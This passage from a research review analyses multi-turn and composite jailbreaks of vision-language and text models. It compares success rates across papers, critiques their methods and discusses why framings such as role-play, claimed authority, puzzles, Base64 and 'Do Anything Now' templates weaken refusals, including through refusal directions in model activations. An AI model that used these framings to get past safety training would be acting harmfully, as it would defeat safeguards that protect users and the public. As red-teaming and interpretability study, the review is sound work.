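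That pattern depends partly on the judges. Das and colleagues scored each answer with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the higher score. When they replaced GPT-4 with Mistral-7B, the rate fell for one model.

| Model | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 73.08% | 91.35% |
| LLaVA-13B | 24.42% | 16.54% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.00% | 52.31% |
| GPT-4o | 35.19% | 67.50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.71% | 68.09% |

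Even where the rate rises, escalation may not be the cause. The second turn asks for a story and the third for instructions, so the third answer is more likely to count as harmful however the conversation began. Das and colleagues compared their attack with other published attacks, the best of which reached 68.57% on GPT-4o in a single turn. They did not test the third question on its own with the same picture, which would have shown how much the first two turns added.

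*Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adapts the conversation to the target model's answers. At each turn, the attacking software tries the message as text alone, with a related picture, and with the picture replacing some of the suspicious words. It keeps the reply closest in meaning to the harmful goal, then moves to the next turn, retries the current one or goes back. On 60 requests, the attack had an average success rate of 96.66% across three open models, compared with 70.55% for Chain of Attack, an earlier text-only method.

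Pictures alone did not produce this lead. When Choi and colleagues added related pictures to Chain of Attack, its average success rate fell to 57.22%, mostly because Llama 3.2 Vision became more cautious. In a smaller test with 30 requests, a text-only version of their own attack scored only 6.67 points lower than the full version. In the same test, one full attempt succeeded 80.00% of the time, three independent attempts 84.44%, and three attempts that learned from earlier failures 88.89%.

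The attack also sends many messages. When Choi and colleagues let the older methods repeat until they had sent about as many messages, Chain of Attack rose to an average of 85.0%, which cut the attack's lead from 26 points to about 12. Sending more messages also makes it more likely that an attack is counted as a success by mistake, because the attack stops as soon as a judge model labels any reply harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, it would flag at least one reply in a set of 20 about a third of the time.

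*Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) describes an attack that stays close to the harmful subject from the start, whereas Crescendo begins with a neutral question and hides its goal. The attacker gives a respectable reason for asking and keeps reinforcing it. In the paper's main example, the user claims to be a police officer, which combines a professional context with a claim of authority.

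The researchers counted two kinds of success. In a direct success, the model answers the harmful question. In what they call para-jailbreaking, it declines but offers a harmful alternative. Para-jailbreaking is a particular risk for models trained to give safe completions, since they try to offer something useful when they cannot answer in full. The table gives results on 100 requests, with and without harmless pictures.

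| Target | Text: total (direct + alternative) | With pictures: total (direct + alternative) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% (96 + 0) | 97% (97 + 0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% (98 + 0) | 98% (98 + 0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% (25 + 34) | 65% (34 + 31) |
| GPT-5 | 63% (12 + 51) | 84% (23 + 61) |

Adding pictures made the attack much more successful on GPT-5, but without a blank-image condition it is unclear whether their content mattered. Most of the successes on GPT-5 also depend on how harmful the judge rated an alternative. The text attack's total on GPT-5 rose to 79% with a weaker attacking model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is hard to explain if the attacker's conversational skill drives the result.

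Wang and colleagues also present theorems showing that intention deception raises the success rate. The first theorem assumes that the method reaches conversations with a likely harmful alternative at least as often as the baseline does. This is close to assuming the conclusion, so the claim depends on the experiments. Crescendo, a baseline in those experiments, succeeded on 2% of the text requests with GPT-5. Another team got about 25% from Crescendo on GPT-5 with a different set of requests, so the baseline may have been weak. Wang and colleagues also did not match the number of messages between methods.

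### Escalation, context or more attempts

A longer conversation gives an attacker more chances as well as more context. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports 35% success against text-only models in a single turn and 86% over five turns, and attributes the gain to gradual escalation. Repetition alone could in principle produce a gain this large, since five independent attempts at 35% would have an 88% chance of at least one success. In practice repetition would probably achieve less, because real attempts are not independent and some requests fail however they are worded.

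The 25% figure for Crescendo comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks on text-only input under common limits. Each attack first had the budget its inventors intended, up to 50 exchanges with the target. It then had at most ten exchanges and could not restart after failing. Finally, the researchers counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results on GPT-5 for 159 requests.

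| Attack | Original budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Much of Chain of Attack's apparent strength came from extra attempts and a lenient judge, and almost all of Foot-in-the-Door's came from the judge. Crescendo did almost as well with fewer attempts. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the strict conditions, generate each message in response to the target's previous reply, while the other three use messages planned in advance. This suggests that feedback from the target helps, although the attacks differ in other ways.

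Context also seems to matter when single prompts and conversations each get one attempt. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two on the same harmful aims and found that the advantage of conversations grew with the number of turns. However, a different system wrote the single prompts, so their quality may have differed.

*M2S* (2025) describes converting whole multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which worked about as well as the originals, and better on many models. The accumulated text may therefore account for most of a jailbreak's effect, while the back-and-forth helps the attacker find that text.

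None of the three studies of conversations with pictures separates these effects. A test could separate them by trying successful conversations on a new model in three forms, with the same number of attempts for each: the last question alone with its picture, the user's messages and pictures combined into one prompt, and the full exchange turn by turn.

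## What combining framings adds

Many of the attacks described so far mix framings. A composite template can succeed because its parts reinforce each other, because their separate effects add up, or because one part produces nearly all of the effect. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the overall success rate alone, so they have to test the parts separately as well as together.

### A puzzle inside a game

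*GAMBIT* (January 2026) describes an attack that combines an expert role, a puzzle and competitive pressure. In a harmless version, the model might play a chef in a cookery quiz. It would be given a photograph of tomato soup cut into shuffled pieces, told that a rival is ahead on points, and asked how to make the dish. The role and the contest are role-play framings, and the puzzle is a distraction framing. If the model refuses, a second model rewrites the role, the situation and the tone, which the researchers call adaptive search.

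The researchers tested the attack on 750 requests in five categories and counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. To measure what each part of the attack contributed, they added its parts in stages on GPT-4o, using two categories of 150 requests each. They also changed single features of the full attack.

| Version of the attack | Self-harm | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.00% | 0.00% |
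| Puzzle | 40.67% | 14.67% |
| Puzzle and game scene | 69.33% | 37.33% |
| Puzzle, game scene and adaptive search | 88.00% | 64.67% |
| The full attack with the picture left intact | 73.33% | 40.00% |
| The full attack with a keyword hidden | 75.33% | 42.00% |

In the table, the largest gain for self-harm came from the puzzle (41 points), and the largest for animals came from adaptive search (27 points). The game scene came second in both categories, with 29 and 23 points, although the paper credits it with the largest single gain.

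These gains also depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts, so no single figure measures the puzzle's contribution. On self-harm requests, the puzzle alone raised success by 41 points, but shuffling the picture added only 15 points when the game scene and the search were already in place. The order had the opposite effect for animals, where the puzzle alone added 15 points and shuffling the picture in the full attack added 25.

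Adaptive search rewrites existing framings and is not itself a framing. In a separate experiment on self-harm requests, the success rate rose from 64.67% before search to 94.00% after 20 rounds. The starting rate is almost five points below the 69.33% in the table for what appears to be the same attack, so differences of that size mean little.

### Whether reasoning makes models more vulnerable

*GAMBIT* also claims that the attack works especially well on models trained to reason step by step before they answer, but the results for all 750 requests do not clearly show this. It attributes the claimed effect to solving the puzzle, which it says leaves fewer resources for safety (see "Why these framings weaken refusals").

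| Models without step-by-step reasoning | Success | Models with step-by-step reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.33% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.13% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 91.07% | QvQ-Max | 91.20% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 88.40% | GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 89.47% |
| GPT-4o | 85.87% | o4-mini | 31.33% |

The attack's success rate averages 76.0% on the reasoning models and 89.2% on the others. Without o4-mini, the reasoning models' average is the higher one, by less than two points. Comparing models from the same company gives no more support. The rates for Alibaba's QvQ-Max and Qwen2.5-VL are nearly identical, while OpenAI's o4-mini is far more resistant than GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o3, which it announced together with o4-mini, to reason about written safety policies, and similar training may explain o4-mini's resistance. The attack still succeeded more often on o4-mini than the three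 earlier attacks in the comparison, the best of which reached 11.73%.

A fairer test would switch reasoning on and off in a single model. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, in both modes. With reasoning off, the model gave harmful answers to 97.4% of role-play prompts on one set of requests and 88.9% on another. With reasoning on, the rates were 91.6% and 88.6%. Reasoning did not make this model more vulnerable to role-play, but it gave little protection.

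### Parts that interfere

Adding more framings does not always make an attack stronger. When the full attack on GPT-4o also hid a keyword of the request, success fell from 88.00% to 75.33% for self-harm and from 64.67% to 42.00% for animals. *GAMBIT* suggests that having to recover the keyword may have made the harmful instruction harder to follow, which fits the trade-off between confusing a model and leaving it able to answer. The higher rates are also the paper's main results for these categories, so the attack behind those results seems to have left the keyword visible, even though the paper describes hiding it as part of the method.

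The researchers also replaced the game scene with each of three well-known text templates, without adaptive search. On self-harm requests, "Do Anything Now" succeeded 8.00% of the time. A template that casts the model as an amoral character reached 10.67%, and one that uses a supposed developer mode reached 18.67%. The puzzle with a plain, unframed question succeeded 40.67% of the time. All three templates also did worse than the plain question in the animals category. GPT-4o had probably learned to recognise their wording.

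In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for interference more systematically. They used 12 text techniques, including role-play, fictional scenarios, claimed privileges and translation. A language model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests using one technique, then rewrote the result using another. Because the order can matter, there are 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

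A pair of techniques passed the study's test if both were still recognisable in the final prompt and the combination succeeded more often than either technique alone. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of pairs passed, and no pair consistently improved success on all three models.

Some pairs failed because one technique destroyed the other. Scrambling the characters first, for example, usually left text that the next technique could not use. Other pairs kept both techniques intact and still did badly. Fictional scenarios alone succeeded 63.1% of the time on the DeepSeek model, 69.9% on GPT-3.5 and 46.6% on GPT-4. Role-play reached no more than 8.3% on any model, and claimed privileges no more than 12.9%. Adding a fictional scenario to a weaker technique often raised success above that technique's own rate, but the pair still did worse than the fictional scenario alone. An attacker who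 had measured only the weaker technique would therefore wrongly conclude that the combination helped.

This comparison is flawed because Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's success rate only from prompts in which both techniques had survived, but calculated the rates for single techniques from all 520. The surviving prompts may be easier or harder than the rest. The rewriting was also mechanical and didn't adapt the second technique to the first, whereas people who write composite templates usually make the parts fit together. The results show only that combining techniques at random seldom works, not that combinations in general seldom work.

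### Thirty elementary strategies

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HACA, an attack that tries to make its parts work together. The paper breaks published attacks down into 30 elementary strategies, 15 for text and 15 for images, only some of which are framings. In each medium, five strategies change how the content is arranged, five change what it appears to mean, and five alter the characters or pixels.

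In HACA, a language model picks one strategy from each of the six groups, and other models then write the text and generate the picture. With up to ten attempts per request, HACA succeeded on an average of 95.48% of 350 requests across five models. Its success rate on GPT-5 was 97.71%, compared with 64.57% for IDEATOR, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison.

The researchers measured the contributions of text and images on 50 requests to GPT-5.

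| Strategies used | Success | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | not given |
| Image only | 24% | 8.70 |
| Text only | 94% | 2.42 |
| Text and image | 100% | 1.90 |

Most of the combined attack's success came from its text strategies. Adding image strategies made it succeed on three more of the 50 requests and take about half an attempt less per request. The image-only version left the harmful request in plain words in the typed prompt, and Zhao and colleagues say GPT-5's filters easily caught it there. Its 24% result is therefore a poor guide to what images can do once the text is disguised.

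In another test, the researchers used text and images together and added the strategies in three stages. Changing the arrangement gave a success rate of 86%, which rose to 98% with changes to meaning and 100% with changes to characters and pixels. Whichever strategy came first was bound to appear to contribute the most, because the first stage left only 14 points to gain.

The exact combination seems to matter less than these results suggest. With strategies chosen at random, the attack still succeeded on 94% of the requests, though it took 3.24 attempts on average. Careful selection mainly reduced the number of attempts. The planning model used an authoritative persona in only 2 of 947 recorded attempts on GPT-5, and both failed. Two attempts are too few to judge the framing, but the failures are consistent with the poor results of plain claims of authority elsewhere.

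### How to test for synergy

Framings are synergistic when their combination succeeds more often than one would expect from their separate effects. Deciding what to expect is difficult. Adding the percentage-point gains doesn't work, because success rates must stay between 0% and 100%, and an effect of the same strength changes the rate much more in the middle of that range than near either end.

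Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If a model refuses a share r of requests, then

log-odds of refusal = ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and higher rates have positive log-odds with no upper limit. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of 4, and each of two framings lowers them by 2, whether or not the other is present.

| Framings | Log-odds of refusal | Refusals | Compliance |
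|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Either one | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Neither framing changed the other's effect on the log-odds of compliance, but in percentage points the combination looks like strong synergy, because each framing adds 10 points alone and the two together add 48. Near the top of the range, the same constant effect looks like diminishing returns. A third framing of the same strength would raise compliance from 50% to 88%, and a fourth only to 98%.

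In *GAMBIT*, shuffling the picture raised the full attack's success rate by 15 percentage points for self-harm and 25 for animals, but in log-odds the gains are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.01. Shuffling apparently had about the same effect in both categories, and the gain in points was smaller for self-harm because that attack was already closer to 100%.

For HACA it is easier to work with the log-odds of success, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed. Image strategies raised success from 8% to 24%, a gain of 1.29. Text strategies alone reached 94%, or 2.75. If the effects simply add up, then

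2.75 + 1.29 = 4.04

which corresponds to a success rate of about 98%, or 49 requests out of 50. The attack succeeded on all 50. With a true rate of 98.3%, that would happen about 42% of the time, so the result needs no synergy to explain it.

This result doesn't rule out synergy either. The plain requests seem to have had one attempt each, while the other versions had up to ten. With ten attempts, more of the plain requests might have succeeded, which would shrink the gain from images and lower the prediction. If the plain requests had also reached 24%, for example, the prediction would be 94%, and 50 successes out of 50 would happen only about 5% of the time. Success rates this close to 100% leave very little room to detect an interaction. Testing harder requests or allowing only one attempt per request would be more informative.

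Using log-odds is a convention, and other reasonable rules give different answers. If each framing had an independent chance of success, two framings that each reach 12% would together reach about 23%, and 50% would count as synergy. Anyone claiming synergy therefore has to state which rule they use. Bugnot and colleagues require only that a pair beat both of its parts, which is a much easier test to pass. The pair in the worked example passes it, with 50% against 12%, even though its framings don't interact on the log-odds scale. Most of the pairs Bugnot and colleagues tested failed even this lenient test, which strengthens the evidence for interference.

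### What people and automated attackers choose to combine

Another way to study combinations is to collect attacks and see which worked. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 students each spent two hours trying to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a text-only model trained on Italian and English. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled every technique they found in each conversation, so many conversations count towards more than one family in the table.

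| Family of techniques | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings found earlier by computer search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Gradual escalation, false premises and harmful examples | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role-play and fictional scenes | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting instructions | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
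| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and disguised spelling | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play was the most common ingredient in combinations, appearing 331 times, usually as an invented AI. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which the researchers class as fiction combined with conflicting instructions, succeeded in 7 of 22 cases (31.8%), well above the rate for either family. But with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 53%. Its lower end is barely above the 15.1% rate for role-play in general, so the true advantage may be very small.

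A conversation that combined role-play, persuasion and conflicting instructions counts in all three rows, so the rows add up to 2,457 conversations, nearly twice the real total. The rates therefore don't show which of the three techniques worked in that conversation.

The students also chose their own techniques, and their nine tasks varied widely in difficulty. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time on the task of getting the model to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt. A technique that students used often on this task would look effective even if it did nothing. Differences in skill may also affect the results, since students who knew more about jailbreaks may have used more elaborate combinations and written better attacks in other ways. The "no technique" row is not a proper baseline either, because students may have asked directly when they expected a task to be easy.

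Counting only successes creates a similar problem in studies of automated attacks. In *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025), a language model combines principles written by people, such as lengthening a prompt or changing its style, and revises the result after each failure. The attack succeeded on 72.5% of requests to Llama-2-70B-Chat, while earlier methods stayed below 50%. Among the successes, the most common main strategy was a single principle, which appeared in 12%, and the most common pair appeared in 9.8%. These shares are not success rates, because a principle that the attacking model chose very often would rank high even if it usually failed.

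Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of choice by extracting 912 strategies from an existing collection of jailbreaks and applying each to the same 125 harmful requests, which gave 114,000 prompts. They ranked the strategies by scoring how close each prompt stayed in meaning to the original request and how much less harmful it looked to a classifier. The ranking therefore measures how well a strategy disguises a request, but a model might still refuse a well-disguised one. They also treated each strategy as a single unit, so the design cannot separate the framings inside it.

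### The full factorial design

A full factorial experiment solves both problems by testing every combination of framings on every request. Three framings, each present or absent, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The experimenter assigns the versions, so skill and difficulty can't favour any of them. The eight versions include each framing alone and each pair, so the results also show whether the effects are additive. All versions need the same number of attempts and the same judge.

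Chowdhury and colleagues ran this experiment on text-only models. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The last column shows the values predicted by adding the effects of the single parts in log-odds.

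| Parts present | Harmful answers | Predicted by addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | – |
| Persona | 17.7% | – |
| Scenario | 19.3% | – |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | – |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 24% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 32% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 35% |
| All three | 80.2% | 41% |

Every combination did much better than adding the separate effects of its parts would predict, which is evidence of synergy. Refusals show the same pattern, falling from 78.0% with no parts to 4.4% with all three, whereas addition predicts about 41%. A persona or scenario that looks almost harmless by itself can therefore have a large effect when combined with other framings, and a safety test that tries framings one at a time would miss this.

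However, the extra effect does not keep growing. All three parts together produced harmful answers 80.2% of the time, well below the roughly 95% expected if each pair's extra effect had carried over in full.

Part of the gain comes from a drop in answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. These made up 25.8% of answers with only a persona and a scenario. Adding the closing instructions cut that share to 15.4% and refusals from 23.6% to 4.4%, while harmful answers rose by almost 30 points. The instructions seem to make the model both less likely to refuse and more likely to give the attacker a usable answer. Counting only refusals would miss the second effect.

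These results seem to conflict with those of Bugnot and colleagues, who found that pairs of framings mostly interfered with each other. The most likely reason is that Chowdhury and colleagues took apart prompts that had each been written as a whole, so the persona, scenario and instructions already suited each other. Four such prompts are a small sample, and their parts may not behave like role-play, distraction and claimed authority in general.

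The labels are also uncertain. In the full data set, which adds Qwen3-14B, the judging process marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as doubtful. The researchers calculated that the interaction between scenario and closing instructions could be positive or negative if all the doubtful and unclassified labels were wrong in the least favourable way. Even under that extreme assumption, the large gains from adding either part to the other remain. The researchers do not claim that synergy is universal.

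A version of this experiment for vision-language models could use a pictured character, a distracting task and a claim of authority as its three parts. Versions without the character would need a blank image as a control. Also running all eight versions on matched harmless requests, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with text, would show whether a combination weakens the model's ability to recognise harm or only makes it more likely to answer requests in general.

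## Why these framings weaken refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the most widely used explanation of why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken*, they traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later researchers have tried to make these ideas more precise, look for them inside models, or replace them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons jailbreaks work as "insufficiently understood".

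### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt can exploit these competing objectives by creating a context in which a refusal would break an instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. It can also exploit mismatched generalisation, where the model understands the prompt because of its broad pre-training, but safety training never covered prompts of that kind.

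Suppose a restaurant has trained a chatbot never to reveal its tomato soup recipe. A user who insists on a reply without apologies is exploiting competing objectives, while one who asks in Morse code is relying on mismatched generalisation.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests. To test competing objectives, they gave GPT-4 rules that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal. It complied with 25% of the requests, compared with 3% when they asked plainly. When they inverted the rules to encourage apologies, it complied with none. The two sets of rules look equally unusual, so it must have mattered whether they discouraged or encouraged the language of refusal.

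The test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it could not read the code. This fits the idea that greater ability creates new gaps for safety training to cover. But GPT-4 complied with only 9% when just the request was in Base64 and 6% when just the answer was, so an unfamiliar input was not enough by itself.

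A successful attack is weak evidence for the idea that inspired it, and the researchers acknowledge that closed models allowed only "indirect confirmation". Shayegani and colleagues tested mismatched generalisation more directly by adding unusual prompt layouts to safety training, after which the vulnerability to those layouts nearly disappeared. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared a cipher made of pictures with an equivalent one in text. The picture cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the text cipher 10.7%, which suggests that safety training on text does not fully carry over to images.

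### Where each framing fits

The 2024 survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* applies both causes to models that take images. The table shows how each cause could explain why the framings weaken refusals.

| Framing | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A refusal breaks character | Safety training may include few requests made through characters |
| Professional context | A refusal fails a user with a plausible need | Safety training may include few requests with a stated purpose |
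| Distraction | A refusal leaves the task unfinished | The mixture of tasks is unfamiliar |
| Privilege escalation | A refusal disobeys an apparent authority | The claimed mode is unfamiliar |
| Gradual escalation | A refusal breaks with the conversation so far | Safety training may consist mostly of single requests |
| Any of these in a picture | The same conflict as in text | Safety training may consist mostly of text |

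Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attribute the success of "Do Anything Now" prompts to competing objectives, and that of long lists of unrelated instructions to mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the success of claims of an educational or research purpose to competing objectives. These attributions are reasonable, but every framing in the table fits both columns.

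It is hard to tell whether role-play weakens refusals because safety training didn't cover it or because staying in character competes with refusing. Claude v1.3 illustrates the difficulty. None of the role-play templates worked on that model, which also refused a harmless question inside them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. If adding those examples solved the problem, earlier training may simply have lacked them. But the same examples would also have taught the model to put refusing above staying in character, which is the change needed if the two objectives were competing.

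Attacks that combine techniques are just as hard to interpret. *Generalization Limits* treats them as a test of mismatched generalisation, because techniques the model resists separately may together produce an input too far from its safety training. But competing objectives predicts the same result, because two reasons to comply can together outweigh a refusal that neither would outweigh alone.

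A better test would change one thing at a time. Reversing an instruction while keeping its style, as in the apology experiment, isolates the conflict between objectives. Training the model on harmless examples of an unusual format, without changing what it should refuse, would show how much the format's unfamiliarity weakens refusals.

### The argument from rewards

Yang, Wang and colleagues explained their Attention-Transfer Attack, which asks for two contrasting answers, with an argument about rewards that builds on the idea of competing objectives. In reinforcement learning, developers often use a reward model to score answers in place of a person. Let R(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

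The argument assumes that R combines helpfulness and safety in a single number. Many training methods do this, but whether it creates a weakness depends mostly on how the two scores are combined. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies them, so a double answer would receive zero reward if its harmful half brought the safety score down to zero.

The next premise is that a refusal earns the highest score when someone makes a harmful request plainly. A good reward model should behave this way, but the published table gives scores only for the framed prompt. If the reward models also preferred harmful answers over refusals when the request was plain, the framing would not explain the preference.

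The central premise is that the framing reverses the order:

R(framed prompt, double answer) > R(framed prompt, refusal)

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this with three public reward models and answers from six vision-language models. The double answer scored higher than the refusal in 57.5% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the reward model and vision-language model used. The averages for the three reward models were about 68%, 83% and 87%. These results support the premise, but the refusals, such as a short apology, were replies to the plain harmful request and did not address the framed task. A fairer comparison would use an answer that completed the harmless part of the task and declined the rest.

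The last premise is that training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is true for the prompts used in training, but an attacker writes a new prompt afterwards. The premise therefore applies to attacks only if the model has learned a general preference for completing such tasks. The public reward models may also differ from the private ones that companies used to train GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

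This explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only what reward models prefer, not how that preference affected the attacked models. To test it, researchers could train two copies of an open model, one with the scores added together and one with them multiplied, then try the same framing on both. If the explanation is right, the copy trained with multiplied scores should resist better.

### A direction for refusal

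Open models let researchers examine a refusal as the model produces it. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activations to find the refusal direction r, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They calculated r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at several layers and token positions, and kept the version that best controlled refusals. Shayegani and colleagues later used the refusal direction to study altered role markers.

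When Arditi and colleagues removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction, 13 open text-only models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction to activations, the models also refused harmless requests, including one for the physical benefits of yoga. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, though scores fell on a test of common misconceptions.

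The experiment shows that changing r changes refusals, but it doesn't establish what r represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r might represent harm or danger. They also caution that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines how one computer-generated string, added to the end of a request, stopped a small Qwen model from refusing. With a random string of the same length, the model's activation still pointed strongly in the refusal direction, but the attack string made it look much like the activation for a harmless request. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their weight from the request to the attack string.

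This is better evidence of distraction than the attention measurements in *StructBreak*, because the random string controls for the effect of extra tokens, and the researchers chose components already linked to refusal. But it comes from one string on one model, and that string is not a framing, so it doesn't show that a role-play or an unfinished task works the same way.

Later work found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that affected refusal independently, and whole cones of directions that did so. A cone here contains every mixture

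λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are basic directions and the λ's are weights that are not negative and not all zero. A framing might therefore weaken one mechanism of refusal and leave another working.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests and replies to incomplete questions or to requests beyond the model's abilities. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of them still had almost the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

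Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. Adjusting a single direction is therefore a good way for researchers to control refusals, but that direction doesn't account for everything that produces them.

### Recognising harm without refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a jailbreak can reduce r without making the request look harmless to the model, so r does not represent harm itself. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the full prompt, which includes the markers after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

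Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals had different effects by giving the model a harmless instruction, then asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. The answer generally stayed no when they added the refusal direction, even though that direction made the model refuse ordinary requests. They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

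In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns on Qwen2.5 7B. They measured both signals in the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
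| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona result is the most direct evidence here about role-play, and it fits competing objectives because the model detects the harm but something else prevents a refusal. The code result looks more like mismatched generalisation, in which the model can follow the request without detecting that it is harmful. Internal measurements can distinguish these two explanations, which predict much the same behaviour.

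The model's compliance with the reworded request is harder to explain because the refusal signal was present. This contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction in the prompt. A strong signal in that direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal. The other directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues may matter, or the signal may have been too weak when the model chose its first words.

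Chua and colleagues argue that the signals return too late in the answer to redirect it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had similarly observed that once a model has begun an answer, pre-training favours continuing it over abruptly reversing. Demanding a particular format may help an attack by constraining how the answer begins. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which the model must answer a multiple-choice question with one letter and has no room for an apology.

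Reasoning before answering could give a model time to act on harm it has recognised. Chua and colleagues studied models that don't reason in this way, so their measurements cannot show whether it helps. Behavioural results suggest that the reasoning has to include a safety check. Reasoning barely protected Qwen3-14B from role-play, and OpenAI's o3 answered one innocuously worded request without consulting its policy. Measuring both signals throughout the reasoning, with and without role-play, would show whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it and answers anyway.

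### How an image shifts the model's internal state

Researchers disagree about whether an image prevents a vision-language model from recognising harm or only from refusing. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, call the older view, that the image prevents recognition, "safety perception failure". Studies that support this view often replace the harmful words in the text with a picture showing the subject. This changes the wording and the image together, and a picture may not clearly convey an abstract subject such as fraud.

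Wei, Li and colleagues kept the harmful request in plain text and added pictures. They tested three open models with up to 19 billion parameters. In the models' activations, harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three separate groups. If the models had answered harmful requests because they failed to recognize the harm, those requests would be expected to fall in the harmless group instead.

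To measure the effect of an image, the researchers compared the activation h with and without it:

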